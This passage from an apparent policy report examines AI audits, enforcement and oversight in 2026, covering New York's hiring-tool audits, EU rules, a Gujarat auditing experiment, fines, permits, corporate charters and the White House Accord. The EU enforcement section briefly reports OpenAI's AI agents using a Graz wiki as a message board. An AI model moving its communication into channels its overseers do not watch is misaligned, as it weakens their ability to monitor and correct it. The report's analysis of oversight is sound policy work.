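Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, did a similar calculation for the audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In the audits that gave the number of applicants with missing data, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that putting all these applicants in one group is unrealistic. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28 percent.

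Some of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected gave almost no information about how the tool worked in practice. Auditors may use test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Employers may also pool their data, so a company can post an audit with little or no information about its own hiring. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues could not find a published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

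### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for the audits and notices of 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a dedicated job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

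The study cannot show whether the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not use hiring software. Others may use it but give the score less weight than an interview, so the law would not cover them. Two employers could use the same tool and only one need an audit, depending on how each weighs the score, which outsiders can't see. An employer might have posted its audit somewhere the students did not look.

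Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that there is no evidence the employer complied, but no way to tell whether it had to. They also emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

Some employers probably did break the law. Wright and colleagues cite interviews from Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), in which several auditors said clients had paid for a required audit and then declined to post it. A lawyer might well advise this, because the maximum fine for a year of daily violations is $547,500, while a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff.

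Selective publication would help explain why only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But not every employer hides bad results. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues studied, 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

### Checking the city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, an elected official whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain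 to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving the quality of the audit or the independence of the auditor. The department had mostly not used its own investigation procedures or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had posted audits, so neither review could find an employer that should have posted one but hadn't.

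The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it had to rely mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had identified.

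Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement. Timko and Schmidt's employer, DCI Consulting, sells these audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. Even with a working hotline, complaints would be a poor way to enforce this law, because a rejected candidate rarely knows how much a tool's score counted.

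### Yearly audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a much broader audit. It applies to the same very large online platforms and search engines that must give researchers data under Article 40. At least once a year, each must pay for an independent audit of whether it meets its obligations under the Act. One obligation is to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the AI systems that recommend posts and videos.

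The platform chooses the auditor, but the Act limits its choice. The audit firm may not sell the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before or after it. The firm may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer its questions. An auditor in New York often has to work with only what the employer and its vendor provide.

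The auditor's overall opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the Commission's detailed rules, failing a single obligation makes the overall opinion negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or justify its refusal in writing. The Commission and a national regulator receive the full report. The platform must also publish it within three months, but may remove confidential information.

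The Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, which is a much less precise standard than an impact ratio. It does not specify, for example, how much a platform must reduce the risk to an election. Two competent auditors could examine the same recommendation system and disagree about whether the platform complies.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

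A conformity assessment is a check that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on the EU market. Makers of machinery and toys have long had to complete one before attaching the CE mark. The AI Act extends this to high-risk AI systems, which must meet requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, education and eligibility for public benefits, the developer does the assessment itself. This is not an audit in the usual sense, because nobody outside the company examines the AI system or its documentation. The developer checks that its quality-management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity,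 attaches the CE mark and registers the AI system in an EU database. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

Some systems need assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. Developers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, must use one unless they have followed official standards or specifications. AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that the law on those products already requires, which often involves a notified body. The developer normally chooses and pays the notified body.

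Self-assessment is cheaper and does not require thousands of qualified auditors who don't yet exist. But a developer that misunderstands a requirement when building a system will probably misunderstand it again when checking it. National authorities can demand the documents later and penalise violations, so the effectiveness of self-assessment depends heavily on how often they do. A developer can also conclude that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task, as long as the developer documents its reasoning and the system does not profile people. This gives developers some of the discretion that makes New York's law hard to enforce. There is no evidence yet of how well these rules work, because the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027.

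| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act, Article 37 | EU AI Act, most listed high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an assessment | Employers using covered hiring tools | Very large platforms and search engines | Developers |
| Standard | Report selection rates and impact ratios; no minimum | The Act's obligations, including reducing systemic risks | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems |
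| Who does it | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | The developer |
| Who chooses and pays | Employer | Platform | The developer |
| Who sees the result | Anyone who finds the summary on the employer's website | Regulators; the public, with redactions | Authorities on request; the public sees a mark and a database entry |

### When a company chooses its own auditor

An auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to overlook problems, and a company has a reason to hire an auditor that will. Brundage and colleagues point out that banning fees that depend on the result is not enough, because the auditor may still fear losing the next contract if its report is unfavourable. They note that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

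Measuring how much this distorts audits is usually hard, because it requires knowing what an honest auditor would have found. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured the distortion through a field experiment in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Many hire a private firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's air emissions and waste water. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. Despite these safeguards, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so auditors were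 probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of the experiment's 473 plants for a reformed system that ran for two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

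Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. The reforms reduced such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

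Average pollution was also lower at plants in the reformed system, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Part of the difference came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they thought the extreme readings were genuine.

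The reforms did not significantly increase the share of readings within the legal limit, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its power for being slightly over the limit. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, it ordered the plant's power cut off or threatened closure over 70 percent of the time. The dirtiest plants therefore faced the most severe penalties if their auditors reported honestly.

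Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, they could not tell how much each contributed. The two-year study was also too short to reveal whether the people doing the repeat checks would eventually collude with auditors. Duflo and colleagues estimated benefits of about $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

### What carries over to AI

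The most useful lesson for AI is that the same auditor can behave quite differently depending on who hires it and whether anyone repeats its work. New York could copy most of the Gujarat system for its audits of hiring tools by collecting fees from employers, assigning auditors at random and giving a second auditor the data from one audit in five. The calculations are simple enough to repeat exactly, and a second auditor would quickly notice randomly generated scores.

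But more honest audits might not make hiring fairer. Plants in Gujarat cut their pollution where they expected penalties, but Local Law 144 has no penalty for a low impact ratio. The city would also need to know which employers the law covers before it could assign them auditors.

Frontier AI is harder to audit than pollution. Two teams using the same equipment should get similar readings from the same waste pipe, and the law sets a limit to compare those readings against. No comparable instrument or limit exists for a claim such as "this model is unlikely to deceive its developer", so two auditors could disagree about it without either being dishonest. The company may also have changed the model by the time the second auditor arrives.

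Random assignment works best with many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. Their organisations specialise in different risks, so a random draw could send biosecurity experts to investigate deception. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business. That seems sensible for embedded evaluators, who need months to understand how a company works.

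### What the proposed remedies would cost

AI companies have promised outside assessments under the White House Accord, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the agreement does not define who is qualified to do them or what counts as independent. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business from tighter rules. The missing definitions still matter, because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

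Accreditation would require auditors to prove their competence and impartiality before they could work. Brundage and colleagues want several tiers of certificate, endorsements for particular specialities, and real consequences for poor work. But accreditation can limit the supply of auditors. After the EU tightened its rules on medical devices, a shortage of notified bodies contributed to its 2023 decision to give manufacturers more time. Desai warns that expensive requirements could also exclude small developers. Gujarat's auditors filed false reports despite being certified, so someone also needs to check accredited auditors' work.

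A public "auditor of auditors" could do that. The usual model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. An equivalent for AI would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors and the AI companies. It could also do its job badly, as New York's consumer department did, and someone else would then have to notice the failure.

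Pooled fees address the conflict of interest most directly. Companies would pay into a fund, and a regulator or independent body would choose and pay the auditors. The EU already charges large platforms a yearly fee for the Commission's supervision under the Digital Services Act, though this does not pay for the Article 37 audits. Meta and TikTok challenged how the Commission calculated the fee, and in 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure. An AI fund could face similar lawsuits. Whoever ran it would need to set fees high enough to pay for careful work, and would gain a lot of influence over which auditors stayed in business.

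Insurers could pay the auditors instead, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. That might work well for accidents that lead to claims, but an insurer has little reason to look for harm that will never cost it anything. Brundage and colleagues say there is little evidence about any of these payment models and do not recommend one, but they want companies to move away from paying their own auditors before the industry grows much larger.

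Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. The wait would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also keep out people who know how AI companies work. Many of them own shares in a former employer, which are hard to sell quickly because the company is private. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do specialist work under a lead auditor who holds no shares in the company. They also want auditors to avoid depending heavily on one client. Other professions often set the threshold for dependence at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees, and auditors would find it hard to stay below that with so few frontier AI companies.

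### The independence of a government tester

A public evaluator does not need to win contracts from the companies it tests, but it can depend on the government in power. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small testing centre in the US Commerce Department. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

In November 2026 the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's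 science and technology director and the national cyber director. According to the same report, the commerce secretary had invited the two directors six months before to co-manage the centre.

Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress CAISSI findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the White House could bring CAISSI more influence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

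The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure that the US continued to lead the field. The statement does not cover whether CAISSI can publish a finding that the White House dislikes.

Neither news story gives evidence that anyone has changed a test result. But CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, so outsiders would struggle to tell if someone had. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped. The centre also lacks a permanent director. The government hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The acting director also runs CAISSI's parent institute.

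New York's Comptroller was in a much stronger position to criticise a government agency because voters across the state elect him, the city cannot dismiss him, and his office published its findings. Congress could give CAISSI some of that protection by setting a fixed term for its director and requiring it by law to publish its findings. CAISSI would still need access to the models. Under President Biden, the leading companies agreed voluntarily to share details with the centre, so a company that disliked its findings could share less.

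## Who can set binding limits on AI developers and deployers

AI companies have voluntarily agreed to share their models with the US government's testing centre, so a company that stopped would break its agreement without breaking the law. A company that breaks other limits may have to pay a fine, withdraw a product or give up a contract. The table lists the main kinds of limit, roughly from the most to the least serious consequences.

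| Source of the limit | Who sets it | What a breach can lead to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislature | Fine or official order | EU AI Act |
| Licence or permit | Regulator | Loss of permission to operate | Utah's AI prescribing pilot |
| General consumer law | Legislature | Penalties and court orders | State suits against OpenAI |
| Contract or insurance terms | Buyer or insurer | Lost contract or unpaid claim | US federal contracts for language models |
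| Company charter | Founders and shareholders | Replacement of directors | Anthropic's trust |
| Voluntary pledge | The company | Damage to reputation | White House Accord |

The order is only rough. For example, losing a large government contract can hurt a company far more than a small fine.

### What the statutes allow

The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had this power since 2 August 2026, and it can fine a company solely for refusing a request for information, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

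California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The legislature had voted for $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated lower figures.

Suppose a company has worldwide revenue of $20 billion a year.

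| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum for this company | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | In force since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

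The company earns $600 million in about eleven days and $1 million in about 26 minutes. California would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach the EU's $600 million. The Commission probably won't often impose the full 3 percent, because it must keep fines proportionate and consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted.

SB 53's penalties apply to large developers that fail to publish a required document or report an incident, make a prohibited false statement, or break their own published safety framework. A court can therefore enforce what used to be only a company's promise. But the company writes the framework and can later weaken it, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises modest. California does not appear to have announced any penalty under the law so far.

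Congress has passed no comparable law. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum penalty, a violation lasting a year would cost about $91 million.

The EU AI Act also sets limits on deployers. Since August, shops that use AI cameras to read customers' emotions have had to put up a notice, and organisations that publish deepfakes have had to label them. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. Enforcement against deployers depends largely on national regulators, and many countries are behind schedule. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that by March, seven months after the deadline,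 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.

### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator with the power to impose large fines may rarely need to use it. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, arranges a regulator's options in a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, where most cases should end. Above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up a step if the company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down once the company fixes the problem.

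Ayres and Braithwaite started with persuasion because it costs regulators little and many managers want to follow the law anyway. Punishing an honest mistake may also teach the company to hide the next one.

But persuasion works much better if the company expects something worse to follow. Suppose the company with $20 billion of revenue could save $50 million by skipping a required safety assessment. If the maximum fine is $1 million, skipping the assessment saves money even if the company is certain to be caught. If the fine is $600 million, skipping it saves money on average only if the chance of a fine is below one in twelve. Reputation and conscience also influence companies, but this calculation explains why a warning letter from one regulator might get a quick reply and a letter from another might not.

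A severe penalty works only if companies believe the regulator will use it. A regulator whose only option is to close a company is unlikely to do so over a late document. Gujarat's pollution regulator, for example, rarely closed plants that were slightly over the limit. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted regulators to have many steps to choose from, from mild to severe. They also worried that friendly persuasion could bring a regulator too close to the companies it supervises, so they proposed letting public-interest groups see the same information as the regulator and take companies to court if the regulator does nothing.

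### How far the EU has climbed

The EU's powers over general-purpose models fit the pyramid fairly well. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report, the Commission can request information, evaluate models, and order a developer to reduce risks or restrict a model's availability. Before issuing an order, it usually holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. It can also fine a company that refuses access to a model.

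The Commission has mostly used its milder enforcement steps. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. They went to more than 30 developers, mainly companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office, according to Cornelißen. The Commission has not disclosed whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one. By early December it had apparently not fined any model developer or ordered one to change a model.

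In September an incident gave the Commission a possible reason to take stronger enforcement action. OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission said two days later that the company had filed an incident report. The law requires such reports "without undue delay". OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before confirming it, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier declined to say when the report had arrived. If the report was late, even a modest fine would show other developers that the Commission takes deadlines seriously.

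Regnier used stronger language than usual, telling reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He also said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Companies may doubt it would, since a recall would also hurt the many European businesses that had built products on the model. A fine doesn't have that drawback, so it is probably the more believable threat.

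The AI Office's size is another reason for doubt. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Large fines require evidence that will hold up in court, and a well-funded company can contest them for years. The unit may be able to build a few strong cases, but not to investigate every developer that ignores a warning.

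### A permit that loosens in stages

When a law relies on fines, the authorities have to find and prove a breach, whereas a permit system requires the company to satisfy the regulator before it begins. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires a permit to release a general-purpose model, but permits are common for particular uses, especially in medicine.

Utah has approved a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The pilot began on 5 October 2026, and the company says it is a first in the United States. Becker's Hospital Review describes the terms in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision after the system has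 made it. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

These stages are likely to catch common errors but may miss rare ones. If the system made a harmful mistake with one patient in 50, a physician who recognised such mistakes would have about an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one among the first 100 patients. If it made one with only one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing any among the first 500 would be about 39 percent. That may be good enough for acne creams, which rarely do lasting damage. A drug with potentially fatal side effects would need close supervision of many more patients.

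Permits like Utah's let a regulator approve something new without first deciding whether it is safe for everyone. They also give the company a reason to do well, because close supervision is expensive. But physicians who have approved dozens of sensible prescriptions may stop reading them carefully. Results from one version of the software are also weak evidence about the next, so a major update should probably send the company back to an earlier stage.

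### Enforcement under general consumer law

Governments can also act against AI companies under laws that do not mention AI. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The states still have to prove their case. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

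SB 53 would be of little use here, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm to one user at a time. State consumer laws are much broader. They generally prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices, and the attorney general can usually ask a court to impose penalties and order the company to change its conduct.

These penalties can exceed those in laws written for AI. California's unfair competition law allows at most $2,500 per violation, but a court may find many thousands of violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The total was about 300 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

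General consumer law also has limitations. A case usually starts after people have been hurt and can take years. Companies may not know in advance what a court will consider unfair. Deception cases depend on what a company told its customers, so a developer that makes bold safety claims may be easier to sue than one that says nothing about safety.

The federal government has similar powers through the FTC, although the FTC normally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It must first obtain an order and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump left out the FTC in September when he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. The FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that it is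 pursuing the industry anyway.

### Buyers and insurers

A customer can write limits into a contract without waiting for a legislature. In July 2025 an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* required US agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. If an agency ends a contract because the seller failed to comply, the seller must pay for removing the model. State benefits offices could also use contracts to set a maximum rate at which a system wrongly terminates people's benefits, and require the seller to pay for each wrongful termination above that limit.

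But buyers don't always want stricter limits. In the dispute that led the Defense Department to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, the department wanted fewer restrictions on military use than the company did. A large customer can use its spending to protect the public or to remove protections.

Contracts also bind only the parties that sign them. A state agency with several suppliers can demand a lot from them, but one that depends on a single contractor to keep its benefits system running may be unable to end the contract.

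Insurers can make safety measures a condition of cover and refuse to pay if a developer or deployer drops them. They can also decline to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A company without cover has to pay its own claims, which gives it some reason to be careful, but no insurer checks what it does.

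### Limits in a company's charter

Anthropic's 2026 filing to sell shares to the public describes an unusual way for a company to limit itself. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly own company stock. In theory, the trustees could replace directors who put profit ahead of safety, without losing money themselves.

The seven co-founders have most of the remaining power. Through a holding company, they own a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except those board seats, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's power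 has no end date, though it can be amended.

Public shareholders therefore have almost no control. That could be good for safety if investors would otherwise push the company to release models faster, but investors who thought Anthropic was being reckless could do little except sell their shares. Much depends on whether the trustees would oppose the founders in a serious disagreement, which cannot be determined from a document.

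The charter gives even less power to people outside the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by Claude could sue under other laws, but not over how the directors struck that balance.

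### Anthropic's changed commitment

A company can also change limits it sets outside its charter, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to hold models back until they had adequate safety measures. In its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic said it would instead publish safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

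This reasoning is plausible if competitors are close behind and would ignore a pause. It is weaker if a pause by a leading company would persuade a government to act or other companies to slow down. Anthropic had the information to judge how far ahead it was, but it also had a large financial interest in concluding that pausing was pointless.

On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this more on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models than on what current models had done. By then it no longer had a general commitment to stop on its own if its safety measures fell short.

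Eight days later, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

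The signatories ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. Their statement may deter some investors or job applicants, but it cannot restore the old promise. SB 53 could not have prevented the change, because it lets developers weaken their frameworks if they explain why.

Anthropic's explanation is also a reason not to rely on any single company's promises. If competition makes it too costly for a careful developer to keep a promise, the same limit has to apply to its competitors. A statute could do that, and so could an enforceable agreement among all the leading developers.

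### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an attempt at such an agreement. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do, including in cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and stop the models from breaking into other systems. A separate internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that these controls work. An independent board committee should receive reports from all three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

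The Accord initially set no dates. The administration formed a task force to oversee it, and the task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on a timetable, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
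|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team; engage an outside auditor; announce how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls; try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

There is no penalty for missing a date. A company could meet all the December deadlines by naming a team, signing a contract with an auditor and announcing a plan, without making any model safer. The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

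Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Its dates still help a little, because journalists and legislators can check on 1 January whether each company has hired an auditor. Before December, a company could always say it was still working on this.

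### Whether voluntary commitments are worth having

Speed is a good argument for voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to the Accord while Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals in an earlier House report on AI, according to Duball. Companies can revise a voluntary standard in weeks, and they know better than most legislators which tests are useful. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the framework a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered (Londono 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

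Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the Accord is meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Companies sometimes hold back without a legal order. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But OpenAI itself decided whether the concerns were serious enough to justify halting, and it could have decided otherwise.

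Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes this objection to the whole Accord in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), arguing that it leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The public can learn little from even an independent and thorough audit if the company chose an easy question. The Accord also does not bind anyone who did not sign it, and the six signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

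Some of the promises may not change much. The Associated Press observed that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously committed to them. In 2023 President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched those earlier promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17 percent. Some companies may have had good security that they didn't describe publicly, so their records could be better than their scores, but outsiders could not confirm that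 most companies had kept this important promise.

The Accord is almost entirely at the persuasion level of the pyramid. On the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails". A company deciding whether to spend more on its audit could reasonably conclude that not doing so would not lead to federal regulation.

General consumer law may provide part of the missing legal threat. If a company falsely announced that an independent auditor had confirmed its controls were working, a state attorney general could sue it for deception. The risk of a suit would deter outright lies but would do little about a company that truthfully described a weak audit.

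The Accord leaves room for a later law, saying it "may make sense to codify these steps". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) had suggested a similar route in July, after AI executives proposed sharing some oversight responsibilities with governments. It recommended accepting the companies' help in writing standards, as long as governments and civil society took part and the results were enforceable. In a related arrangement that Ayres and Braithwaite called "enforced self-regulation", each company writes rules suited to its own business, a public agency approves them, and breaking them is an offence. SB 53 comes close, but California cannot reject a company's framework for being too weak.

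## Who can stop or withdraw an AI system, and how fast

The threat of a fine may make a company more careful, but somebody still has to switch off a faulty system. That requires both the technical ability to stop it and the authority to order the stop, which different people often hold. An engineer may be able to shut down a model in minutes but could lose her job for doing so without permission. A judge can order a shutdown but needs people with access to the servers to carry it out.

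Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control from institutional control. An organisation has institutional control only if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use the technical means of stopping or withdrawing a system. The table shows who usually has each kind of control.

| Holder | Technical ability | Source of authority | What may keep running after a stop |
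|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can shut down or change models on its own servers | Ownership | Copies that other people have downloaded |
| Deployer | Can stop using the system in its own work | Control of its own operations | The same system at other customers |
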